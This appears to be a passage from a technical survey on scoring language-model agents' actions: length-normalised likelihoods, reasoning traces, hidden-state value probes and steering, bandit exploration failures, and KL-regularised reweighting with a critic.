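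GLAM's commands are all about the same length. With commands of different lengths, the product of token probabilities tends to favour the shorter ones. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, while four tokens with probabilities of 0.7 give 0.24, even though the model found each token of the longer command easier to predict. A general score for a command of K tokens is

score(a) = (1/K^λ) × Σ log p(wⱼ | s, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

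With λ = 0, the score is the logarithm of the product of the token probabilities. With λ = 1, it is the average log-probability per token. This corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.5 for the short command and 0.7 for the long one, so the long command now ranks higher.

### Averaging by token and by word

In *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared three rules for scoring actions in a method called TWOSOME. The first multiplies the probabilities of an action's tokens. The other two divide the action's log-probability by its number of tokens or its number of words. They tested the rules with LLaMA-7B, a small open model, on two cooking tasks in a version of Overcooked and two household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator.

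The model's published token probabilities from before training make it possible to see what each rule does. In one situation, the agent is making a tomato and lettuce salad and holds an unchopped tomato, which it should put on one of the two cutting boards.

| Command | Plain product | Average per token | Average per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| serve the dish | 49.0% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| pick up the lettuce | 31.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
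| pick up the tomato | 16.2% | 15.7% | 15.2% |
| put the tomato on the first cutting board | 0.1% | 17.1% | 20.1% |
| put the tomato on the second cutting board | 0.1% | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| three other commands | 3.5% | 18.5% | 15.5% |

Each rule ranks a different command first, and only the per-word average ranks a correct one first. An agent that chose commands by the plain product of their word probabilities would usually try to serve a dish it had not made.

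Length explains only part of the 0.1%. The word "first" has a probability of 0.43% where it appears in the command, so it alone makes the command about 230 times less likely. The next word, "cutting", lowers the probability by less than a factor of two. People rarely say which cutting board they mean, and in the kitchen with one board, "cutting" had a probability of 54% directly after "on the". Much of the apparent length penalty therefore comes from competition with a shorter phrasing that is not in the list.

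Tan and colleagues prefer to average by word because a word's later tokens are nearly certain once its first token is known. For example, LLaMA splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" ranges from 0 to 20%, depending on the situation, and "op" then follows with a probability of 90 to 99%. Averaging by token counts "op" as a separate, easy prediction, which raises the score of any word the model splits.

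Averaging per word can also favor the wrong command. In the simpler tomato salad task, with an unchopped tomato on the board, the agent should choose "chop the tomato". The plain product gives this command 37.9% and "pick up the tomato" 38.3%, and averaging per token keeps them nearly equal. Averaging per word gives chopping 26.3% and picking up 36.2%, because both commands have five tokens but "pick up the tomato" is divided by one more word.

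Tan and colleagues then trained the model on rewards from the environment. With averaging by token or by word, the agent succeeded in every test episode of all four tasks. With the plain product, it averaged 67% on two of the tasks because one training run in three failed. The researchers suggest that an agent that keeps serving the wrong dish may learn not to pick up the tomato, because picking it up makes "serve the dish" available. In the two cooking tasks, the agent learned faster with averaging by word than by token, but its final success rate was no higher. These results show that the scoring rule affects how well training starts, but they do not show that averaged likelihoods are good enough to act on without training.

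Small changes to a command's wording can affect its probability as much as the scoring rule does. At the start of the tomato salad task, "take the bowl" has a probability of 44.7% under the plain product. In the tomato and lettuce task, Tan and colleagues wrote "take the empty bowl" so that the agent would not pick up the bowl too early, and the command's probability at the start was 0.7%. Later in that task, when the agent should take the bowl, the probability is still only 0.5%.

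### What averaging adds

It is unclear why averaging helps. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that it roughly imitates their own correction. If every token were equally common in general text, with probability q, a phrase of K tokens would have a generic probability of q^K. Dividing by that adds a fixed amount to the log-probability for each token. Averaging also favours longer phrases, but it divides the log-probability by K, so the two rules can rank phrases differently. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, averaging scored 77.2% with the largest GPT-3, compared with 57.6% for plain probability and 53.5% for the correction. On ARC Easy, plain probability scored higher than both.

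Averaging can also reverse the bias, favoring actions padded with predictable tokens. If a command has two tokens with probability 0.5 each, adding six tokens with probability 0.99 each raises the geometric mean from 0.50 to 0.83, although only the original two tokens are uncertain. *Back to Basics* (2026), which uses such averages to train reasoning models, reports that only about 20% of token positions substantially influence what follows. It averages over those positions alone because the nearly certain tokens would dilute the signal. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) describes the same bias in methods that choose training examples by log-probability, which tend to prefer samples with longer reasoning steps.

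Averaging also makes the policy more random. For a four-token command, it has the same effect as raising the command's probability to the power 1/4, which shrinks the differences between commands. In the table, the five commands' probabilities range from 0.1% to 49% under the plain product, but only from 12% to 20% under the average per word. An agent that samples from this policy puts the tomato on a board only 39% of the time, even though the right action now ranks first.

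When scores are averaged over tokens, a list with many near-duplicates of one action will favour that action. Under the plain product of token probabilities, two phrasings of an action split its probability between them. Averaged scores don't divide up a fixed total, so each phrasing keeps a high score of its own, and listing an action twice can nearly double its share.

### Free text and the rule that reads it

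When the model writes freely, a program needs a rule for turning its text into a legal command. The action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that the rule maps to it, as in Yan and colleagues' definition. This keeps the action's probability from being split among different phrasings, provided that the rule covers them. Nobody can compute the full sum, but sampling can estimate it. With 100 samples, the estimate for an action whose true probability is 0.30 will typically be within about 5 percentage points of that value.

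The program's rule for handling text that is not a legal command is part of the policy. In the original mug example, the model produces such text with probability 0.20. If the program discards it and asks again with the same prompt until it gets a legal command, the probabilities of going to the desk, cleaning the mug and opening the drawer are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as in the first table. If the program instead treats all illegal text as "open drawer", the probabilities are 0.48, 0.24 and 0.28, so opening the drawer becomes more likely than cleaning the mug.

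Some programs instead block illegal tokens as the model writes, which produces yet another policy. *CollabFlow* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, has an example in which two legal strings each have probability 0.09, so scoring whole strings gives each a one-half chance. Suppose the model starts with "clean" 90% of the time and then continues with "mug" 10% of the time, while it starts with "go" 10% of the time and then continues with "to desk" 90% of the time. Both commands then have probability 0.09. If the program blocks illegal tokens, however, the agent cleans the mug 90% of the time, because "mug" is the only legal continuation of "clean".

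Rescaling also hides how much probability the model originally gave the legal commands. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which rescales scores over legal actions to study how models gather evidence, notes that the result does not recover the full model's probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' figures, the eight commands in the tomato and lettuce situation have a combined probability of about 0.5% before rescaling. The 49% for "serve the dish" is a share of that 0.5%, so it is weak evidence of what LLaMA-7B would have written if it were not limited to those commands.

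### Reasoning before acting

Many agents write out some reasoning before each command, and the reasoning then becomes part of the text on which the command's probability depends. If z is a possible reasoning trace, the action's probability is

π(a | s) = Σ p(z | s) × p(a | s, z), over all traces z

Suppose that 35% of the traces at the sink mention that the mug is dirty. The probability of "clean mug" is 0.98 after such a trace and 0.02 after any other. The model therefore cleans the mug about 36% of the time (0.35 × 0.98 + 0.65 × 0.02). But sampling one trace and reading off the probability of "clean mug" gives either 0.98 or 0.02, which makes the model look almost certain, even though most of the uncertainty lies in which trace it writes. Averaging over 20 traces still leaves a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

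Scoring the trace and the action together does not solve this. The joint log-likelihood splits into two parts:

log p(z, a | s) = log p(z | s) + log p(a | s, z)

*PiCSAR* (2026) calls these reasoning confidence and answer confidence, and uses their sum to choose among sampled solutions to mathematics problems. This improved accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 11.7 points. The method selects one piece of text and does not give the probability of an action, since many different traces may lead to the same action.

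An average over the whole text is even less informative about the action. *LUMOS* (2026) uses length-normalised likelihood to measure how strongly a model prefers an answer. For questions that require reasoning, it computes this score over the question, reasoning and answer together. If 300 tokens precede a one-token answer, making that answer ten times less likely lowers the average token probability by less than 1%.

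*Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces open-ended reasoning traces with a choice among six sentences that the researchers wrote in advance. The agents answer questions about images and can search the web, search by image, zoom in or give an answer. One of the six sentences says, in effect, that the agent recognises the thing in the picture but lacks the fact in question and should look it up. Before each action, the program scores each sentence by its average log-probability per token, because a plain sum would favour the shortest sentence. It then samples one sentence in proportion to the exponentials of these scores and inserts it into the prompt, and the model writes the action.

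The experiments used open models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Under one training method, the 4-billion-parameter agent that chose its reasoning from fixed sentences answered 61.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for an agent that wrote its own reasoning and 58.9% for one that did no reasoning. Choosing a sentence took 0.06 seconds per turn instead of 0.90. Under two other training methods, the agent with fixed sentences did slightly worse than the one that wrote freely. When the program scored only the number of each sentence, such as "[1]", accuracy fell to 59.0%, even though the same sentences went into the prompt afterwards. The wording of the sentences therefore provided useful information for choosing between them.

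Because there are only six possible traces, a program can compute the exact probability of any command by summing over them. In 99.9% of the experiment's turns, the agent took the type of action that the chosen trace called for. Training had rewarded this match, however, so the figure does not measure how closely an ordinary model follows its own reasoning.

### A perfectly normalised likelihood

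If one could sum the probabilities of every phrasing of an action and average over every reasoning trace, the result would be the policy itself, π(a | s). Normalizing for length would only distort it, because the sum already includes the short phrasings. The action values would still have to come from another source.

In Overcooked, each cutting board holds only one item. Tan and colleagues observe that a language model may keep trying to put lettuce on a board that already holds a tomato. No scoring rule can correct this, because the model's probabilities don't reflect the limit.

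The last step of the tomato salad task shows the same gap in measured probabilities. The agent is holding a bowl of chopped tomato and only has to serve it to earn the full reward. The plain product gives "take the bowl" 58% and "serve the dish" 21%. Averaging by token lowers serving to 18% and averaging by word lowers it to 15%, and both make putting the bowl on the cutting board the most likely action.

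## What experiments show when a language model recommends actions

An agent that carries a dirty mug to the desk may have failed in one of three ways. The model may have no good estimate of what each command leads to. It may have such an estimate, in its written reasoning or its internal activity, and still give a worse command the highest probability. Or it may never have tried a command that would have revealed a better option, such as opening a drawer that holds a clean mug. All three failures lower the score in the same way, but the first calls for a source of value estimates, the second for a way to make existing estimates influence the choice of command, and the third for more varied experience. Most experiments designed to distinguish these failures use small or mid-sized open models in games, mazes and a mock shop.

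### Judging a situation and choosing an action

A model can be good at judging how well a task is going and poor at deciding what to do next. Klissarov and colleagues compared the two abilities. As a direct policy, GPT-4o wrote each action itself, with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and rounds of self-criticism in its prompt. As a judge, a smaller open model (Llama 3 for text, PaliGemma for images) looked at two observations from a task and picked the one that showed more progress. The researchers fitted a reward r to these judgements, so that

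P(the judge prefers o₁ to o₂) = exp(r(o₁)) / (exp(r(o₁)) + exp(r(o₂)))

They then trained a separate, conventional reinforcement learner on this reward alone.

GPT-4o matched the reinforcement learner on a set of web-form tasks but did much worse at the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and controlling a simulated robot arm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Gemini model from the same period did about as well as GPT-4o. Learners trained on the judge's rewards averaged 89.9 on a normalised scale, compared with 86.3 for learners trained on rewards that people had designed.

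The reinforcement learner had trained in the environment and GPT-4o had not, which explains part of the difference. In a further comparison that allowed each method a million environment samples, the learner with the judge's reward succeeded 72% of the time, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning alone succeeded 9% of the time. A language model that imitated expert data reached 87% but needed several hundred times as much computation.

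Another explanation is that ranking actions requires a model to predict where each action leads, as well as to judge states. Klissarov and colleagues found these predictions unreliable. When a model had to write out the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. Adding the judge's reward to GPT-4o's prompt did not significantly change its play, as one would expect if the model did not know which action would raise that reward. The researchers think other factors also contributed in Wordle.

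The judge's ability also depends on whether the rules are familiar. In a version of Wordle with altered colour codes, its rewards correlated very poorly with the optimal state values until the prompt included hints about the new rules.

### Action values in hidden states

Luo and colleagues looked for action values inside three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. The researchers used *linear probes*, which multiply these numbers by fixed weights and add up the results, to predict the values of actions. They used hidden states from the prompt only, before the model had written any reasoning or action.

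The action values came from the shortest known route in the maze and from 40 sampled continuations in WebShop. In the maze, the probe learned to predict the values of all four moves from 1,200 maps, and the researchers kept 100 maps for tuning and 100 for testing. In WebShop, its task was to identify which of two products had the higher value. The candidates were the model's most likely click and up to two others that appeared often in samples from the model.

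The table compares the probe's answer with the model's most likely action in the same states.

| Environment and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Maze, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Maze, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
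| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call the pattern in the second column *value-policy dissociation*. In the maze, the probe was right in at least 95% of the states where the model was wrong. The probe also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forced a detour, so it was measuring more than the number of rows and columns between the agent and the goal. The WebShop result is less clear, because a simple measure of word overlap between the request and the product already predicted value well.

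The table counts ranking errors regardless of how much the actions differ in value. The WebShop test includes every pair of products whose average scores differ, however slightly, and those averages are uncertain. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of 40 scores each will typically be off by about 0.09. The models chose the better product in 49 to 55% of states, about as often as chance, so many of the pairs may have been close to ties.

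The value probe's success shows that the hidden state contains enough information for a simple formula to rank the moves. It does not show that the models "knew" the better action, because a probe can extract information that the model never uses. The maze prompt states the agent's position, the goal and every cell seen so far, and another probe recovered this map without error in 72 to 80% of states. The value probe was also trained on the correct values for 1,200 maps, which the model was not.

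*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar gap in single medical decisions. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B scored a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts these figures to report a gap of 53 percentage points, although the first measures ranking and the second measures detection. A model could rank the cases almost perfectly and still miss many hazards if it flagged only the most extreme ones.

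### Changing a choice through the hidden state

If the model uses the value information, editing the hidden state should change its choice. Luo and colleagues first shifted the hidden state in the direction that raises the probe's score for the better action. When they scaled the shift to match the value change indicated by the probe, the model's preferences barely changed.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers. The first is the action's value plus an unrelated quantity n, and the second is n. The best probe for the value subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Suppose the model's later layers add the two numbers instead. Adding (1, −1) to the hidden state raises the probe's reading by 2 but leaves the sum unchanged. But when the value itself rises by 1, the hidden state changes by (1, 0) and the sum rises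 by 1.

*Natural Value Transport* (NVT) imitates the second kind of change. The researchers collected pairs of cases that differ in value. In the maze, the two prompts in a pair were identical except that one marked a certain cell as blocked and the other marked it as free. In WebShop, a pair was two products on the same page. For each pair, they recorded the difference in value, Δv, and the difference in hidden state, Δh. They then fitted a matrix B that predicts one from the other, by minimising

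Σ ‖Δh − BΔv‖² + a penalty on large entries in B

To favour an action, the researchers chose a desired change in value, δv, and added a multiple of Bδv to the hidden state. Doing this in the later layers shifted the models' preferences fairly consistently. Random edits of the same size did not reproduce the pattern, and neither did versions of NVT with the learned correspondence scrambled. Edits of the same size along the probe's direction worked at some layers but followed no consistent pattern across tasks.

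Luo and colleagues then let the probe choose a target action and used NVT to push the model towards it during whole episodes.

| Outcome | Qwen 7B | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, success rate | 14% → 30% | 58% → 64% | 59% → 68% |
| WebShop, mean reward | 0.473 → 0.501 | 0.417 → 0.458 | 0.358 → 0.452 |

The maze figures come from only 100 test maps, so a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing each model on the same maps with and without steering reduces the uncertainty, but the gains of 6 and 9 points could still be partly due to chance. The software also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the highest-scoring valid move, so steering may not account for all of the improvement.

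The WebShop figures cover only the 454 to 671 episodes per model in which the agent had to choose among several products at least once, so they are not comparable with results on the full set of 1,502 tasks, where the unsteered 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.293. Steering changed 42.3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's evaluated decisions but raised its reward by only 0.028. This fits the suspicion that many of the model's ranking errors had little effect on reward. The probe ordered about 80% of product pairs correctly, and its mistakes must also have reduced the gain.

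In the maze, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter model ranked the best move first in 97.9% of states, yet the steered agent solved only 30% of the maps. An agent that always took the probe's top-ranked move might have done much better. Luo and colleagues did not test this because they wanted to know whether steering would change the model's own choices, but other researchers do build critics on hidden states.

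### The belief-action gap

A poor action can also follow from a mistaken idea of the current state. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate this cause from a failure to act on what the model has represented. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. It saw the whole grid at every step but had no record of its earlier moves. The researchers trained probes to estimate a belief q(s), the probability that the hidden state assigns to each possible state s. They also estimated g(s, a), the value of the state that action a leads to from s. The expected regret of the chosen action aₜ then splits into two parts:

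belief-action gap = max over a of E[g(s, a)] − E[g(s, aₜ)]

value of state information = E[max over a of g(s, a)] − max over a of E[g(s, a)]

Each E is an average over states, weighted by the belief q. The belief-action gap is the loss from not taking the best action given the belief, and the value of state information is the loss from not knowing the true state.

For example, suppose the belief gives a probability of 0.7 to a state in which moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, and 0.3 to a state in which these values are reversed. Moving right has an expected value of 0.7, and moving left has an expected value of 0.3. An agent that moves left has a belief-action gap of 0.4. Knowing the state would raise the best achievable value from 0.7 to 1, so the value of information is 0.3, and the total regret is 0.7.

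Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities over 3,194 decisions, comparing actions the model had to give immediately with actions it gave after reasoning. Reasoning cut the belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the value of state information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, so total regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The decoded beliefs also became less certain, with entropy rising from 1.494 to 2.085. In states the belief probes had not seen in training, the belief-action gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199, but total regret hardly changed.

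Okcu and colleagues inferred the values in this calculation by looking for ones that would make the model's own choices likely, so the values are not task returns. An agent that always carried a dirty mug to the desk would appear to value dirty mugs on desks, and its belief-action gap would be zero even though it never completed the task. A small gap therefore means that the agent's choices are consistent, though they may be bad.

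The inferred values also fit the model's behaviour poorly. In new states, they predicted 29.2% of the actions the model chose without reasoning and 45.2% of those it chose with reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. The researchers fitted separate values before and after reasoning, so the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may partly reflect a change of scale.

After reasoning, the probe located the agent exactly in 13.1% of new states, down from 34.8%. This rise in uncertainty does not necessarily mean that the model could no longer determine its position, because the probe read only the last three reasoning tokens, while the model could still use the grid in its prompt. When the researchers asked the model directly about its surroundings, its answers became slightly more certain around the point where it settled on an action.

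### How reasoning text moves the choice

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the choice formed by stopping the model at many points in its reasoning and making it answer. The probability of the action it would eventually take rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. In the median case, the most probable action stopped changing about halfway through.

Few of the 682 changes in the leading action came from correcting a mistake about the grid. The model's answers to six factual questions switched between right and wrong in only 14 cases. In 161 cases, the leading action changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these, all six answers stayed correct. In three reported examples, the model correctly said that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way.

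The reasoning text strongly affected the action. When the researchers attached reasoning from one decision to the prompt of another, the action that went with the reasoning had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the action that went with the prompt. In another test, they added a sentence saying that the second most likely action was correct. The model switched every time when its leading action had a probability below 0.70, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases.

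Edits to hidden states had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues edited up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a probe could predict how decided the model was. Pushing the hidden states towards a chosen action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the entire hidden state of those tokens with one from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

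Luo and colleagues had more success with the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, but they edited the prompt's hidden states before the model began reasoning. By the end of a long chain of reasoning, the earlier text may already favour one action, and editing the last few tokens leaves that text in place. This could explain the difference, but neither study tested it.

An agent program can therefore greatly change an action's likelihood by changing the text before the action, whether or not that text contains accurate information about the action's value.

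### Greedy choices and untried actions

Sometimes the model cannot estimate an action's value because it has never tried the action. A *multi-armed bandit* isolates this problem by having the agent choose repeatedly among several buttons, each with its own unknown average reward. Every press earns a reward, and pressing a new button also provides information about its average.

The value of exploring depends on how much of the task remains. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.6, and a second gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With ten presses left, an agent that stays with the first button gets 6.0 in total. If it tries the second button once, it gets 0.5 on average from that press. It can then use the better button for the other nine presses, which give 0.68 each on average, for an average total of 6.62. With only two presses left, staying gets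 1.20, while trying the second button gets 1.18 on average.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave such games to the open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each game lasted 50 presses, and the prompt listed every earlier choice and reward. When the models reasoned step by step in games with ten buttons, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without this reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. The models rarely tried a new button after the first ten presses. Schmied and colleagues call this *greediness*, which means preferring the best action found so far and leaving others untested.

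Schmied and colleagues also found a *frequency bias*, a tendency to repeat whichever action appears most often in the prompt, even if its reward is low. To measure it, they wrote histories of random play that ended with one button repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time. The largest did so only 14% of the time, though it remained greedy. Ortega and colleagues' analysis predicts this kind of error when a model treats its own past actions as evidence about what the writer of the text would do next. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training on text.

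### Correct calculations followed by other actions

Schmied and colleagues then tested whether the largest model would follow a calculation of its own. They asked it to apply UCB, a standard bandit rule. In the version that appears in their training examples, a button that the agent has pressed n times gets the score

average reward so far + √(1/n)

An untried button has an infinite score, so the agent first presses every button once. After that, the rule gives higher scores to buttons that have produced high rewards or that the agent has pressed only a few times.

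The model wrote out these scores and then chose a button. In 87% of cases, it correctly identified the button with the highest score. In those cases, it pressed that button 21% of the time and took the greedy action 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). Schmied and colleagues call this the *knowing-doing gap*.

An action counts as greedy if it has the highest score among the buttons already tried, and as optimal if it has the highest score among all buttons. These are the same once the agent has tried every button, so the greedy errors must come from steps at which some button was still untried. At those steps, the model had worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried. The 58% therefore reflects a tendency not to explore as well as a failure to act on a calculation, and it may not apply to tasks that need no exploration.

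A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed mainly at the calculation. *PaperGuide* (2026), a paper about agents that read scientific articles, repeated the test with three buttons. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of steps, and it chose the right button in 41.6% of those, compared with a third for a random choice. The paper's own trained agent did slightly better, at 16.5% and 50.3%.

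### What reward training changed

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned the two smaller Gemma models using the rewards earned by the models' own reasoning and actions. Training lowered regret for both. The share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. In histories with up to ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, though the bias remained strong in more repetitive histories. An extra reward of 1 for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

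The most effective change was to have the program make the agent try each button once at the start, which needed no training and brought the 27-billion-parameter model close to the performance of UCB. The model could evidently use reward information once it had it, so its main weakness in these games was collecting that information. Supervised training on examples of UCB play also brought the 2-billion-parameter model close to UCB, whether or not the examples included written reasoning.

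Fine-tuning also helped in tic-tac-toe, where each move changes the later choices. With a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the smallest model's average return against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, the value of a draw. The agent played this well only when the prompt listed the legal moves.

These results show that training on rewards improved play, but they are weaker evidence that it closed the knowing-doing gap. The 87% figure comes from the 27-billion-parameter model, while the training results come from the smaller models. The researchers also acknowledge that 50 presses are too few for a fair test with 20 buttons.

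### Action names that discourage exploration

Renaming a button can change what a model explores, even when the rewards stay the same. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave models three buttons that paid 75, 50 and 25. In one condition, the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" matched the rewards. The researchers swapped "Highest" and "Lowest" in a second condition and used random strings as labels in a third. The table gives regret on a scale where 0 means always pressing the best button and 1 always pressing the worst.

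| Model | Helpful labels | Random strings | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

UCB, a standard rule that ignores names, had a regret of 0.15, so Qwen and Gemini explored about as well as UCB when the names were random strings. When the names were misleading, the two open models kept pressing "Highest", which gave a reward of 25, and often failed to discover that another button gave three times as much. Misleading names affected Gemini much less in this game, but its regret rose to 0.56 when it had to recommend clothes with misleading descriptions. Each condition had only ten runs.

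It is reasonable to try a button called "Highest" first, since names are usually informative. But it is a mistake to rely on the name instead of testing it, since the test takes one press.

Austin and colleagues also subtracted 100 from every reward, which made all the rewards negative but left the differences in reward between the buttons unchanged. The models then explored much more. The researchers think that models learn from text what a good score looks like, and so treat a positive number as a good score.

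### Tests on frontier models in 2026

No published study appears to have compared decoded action values with choices in a 2026 frontier model. Luo and colleagues' method requires access to hidden states, which outsiders don't have for closed models. The closest test, *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), uses what the models write. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 managed a simulated importer's stock for 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and a supplier's health, affected costs. Each week, the agent saw noisy signs of these conditions, wrote down what it thought was happening, and placed an order.

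The researchers compared each agent's costs with those of two programs. The first ordered up to a fixed stock level and ignored the symptoms. The second calculated the probability of each hidden condition from the same observations as the agent, simulated about 200 possible futures, and chose the cheapest action. A skill score of 0 means the agent did as well as the first program, and 1 means it did as well as the second.

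Across 50 simulated histories per model, the four models identified 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two of the models did worse than the program that ignored the symptoms, although they noticed problems slightly sooner than the other two.

The models erred both by buying too little protection against shortages and by buying too much. In histories with long-lasting problems, every model ran out of stock in 34 to 43% of the weeks in which it had correctly diagnosed trouble. Some of these shortages reflect how severe those weeks were. But the two models with the lowest skill scores ran out least often, and they appear from their records to have overpaid for protection. A unit costs $15 by air and $4 by sea, and a missed sale costs $20, so replacing a sea unit with an air unit is worth the extra $11 only when the chance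 of preventing a missed sale is above 55%. An agent can correctly diagnose port congestion without estimating that chance.

Deb and Krishnan describe the result as a gap between knowing and doing. It could equally be a gap between knowing the state and knowing the value of each action, since the written diagnoses do not show whether the models had estimated the costs correctly. The better program also had the advantage of using the simulation's exact probabilities, whereas the models received only a description in words.

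## Reweighting the model's probabilities by action value

At the sink, the command the language model rates most likely succeeds 10% of the time, while another command succeeds 80% of the time. The most widely used correction treats the language model as a prior policy and moves probability from low-value actions to high-value ones. It keeps the likelihoods because a critic only estimates action values, and the likelihoods add useful information, such as which commands make sense in a kitchen. An agent with exact action values could ignore the likelihoods and take the best action.

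### The rule and its derivation

The new policy π should have a high expected action value and stay close to the prior policy p. The KL divergence measures how far it has moved:

KL(π ‖ p) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a) / p(a))

This is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on actions that p makes unlikely. For a single state, the problem is to

maximise Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − α KL(π ‖ p), subject to Σₐ π(a) = 1

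As for the ideal expert, setting the derivatives to zero makes Q(a) − α log(π(a)/p(a)) the same for every action. Since the probabilities sum to one, this gives

π(a) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σₐ p(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

The ideal expert's formula is the special case in which the prior gives every action the same probability. Dividing one action's probability by another's removes Z:

π(a)/π(b) = p(a)/p(b) × exp((Q(a) − Q(b))/α)

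Only the differences between action values affect the policy, so using advantages instead would not change it. The rule has these effects for the agent at the sink.

| Action | Prior | Action value | α = 1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go to desk | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.462 | 0.107 | 0.002 |
| clean mug | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.465 | 0.879 | 0.998 |
| open drawer | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
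| Chance of success | 30.5% | | 42% | 71% | 80% |

The prior makes the desk twice as likely as the sink, while the difference in value multiplies the sink's probability relative to the desk's by exp(0.70/α). These effects cancel at α = 0.70/log 2, or about 1.01, which is why the first two actions nearly tie at α = 1.

At α = 0.25 the new policy has a KL divergence of 0.73 from the prior, so it scores 0.714 − 0.25 × 0.73 = 0.53 on the objective. Always cleaning the mug would score 0.80 − 0.25 × 1.20 = 0.50, and the unchanged prior scores 0.305. Someone who trusts the critic completely has no reason to penalise divergence from the prior. The right α depends on how large the critic's errors are.

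### The rule as an application of Bayes' rule

Yan and colleagues reach the same formula by another route. They introduce a yes-or-no variable O that marks an episode as a good one, with a probability proportional to exp(return/α). Bayes' rule then says how likely each action is, given that the episode turns out to be good:

P(a | s, O = 1) ∝ p(a | s) × P(O = 1 | s, a)

The language model supplies the first factor. For the second, they use exp(Q(s, a)/α), which gives the reweighting rule.

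That last step is an approximation when the return after an action can vary. The exact factor is the average of exp(return/α) over the episodes that might follow. At α = 0.25, a successful episode counts about 55 (e⁴) times as much as a failed one, and the probabilities at the sink become 0.22, 0.76 and 0.02. "Go to desk" keeps more probability than under the approximation because Bayes' rule reweights whole episodes, including the few in which the model carries the dirty mug to the desk, notices the mistake and goes back. An agent that drew every command from these reweighted episodes would succeed 96% of the time. In the table above, by contrast, only one command is changed and the unmodified model chooses all later ones.

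The exact calculation is safe only if the environment is deterministic. If outcomes depend partly on chance, reweighting whole episodes treats good luck as something the agent can choose. Asking a model for a high return has the same problem. The derivation from KL divergence avoids it because it uses the average return.

### Sampling candidates and choosing among them

Applying the formula directly requires the probability of every command, which is hard to compute for a model that writes freely, so Yan and colleagues use samples instead. At each step, their program gives the current situation and the available commands to Qwen-1.5 7B, a small open model. It then samples k answers from the model, usually five, and maps each one to a command. A critic estimates the action value of each candidate, and the agent picks one with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The critic consists of BERT,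 an older language model that turns the text of a state and a command into numbers, and a small network, the only component that is trained, which turns those numbers into a value.

The critic learns from what happens after each command. Its target is

r(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over the k candidates in the next state s′

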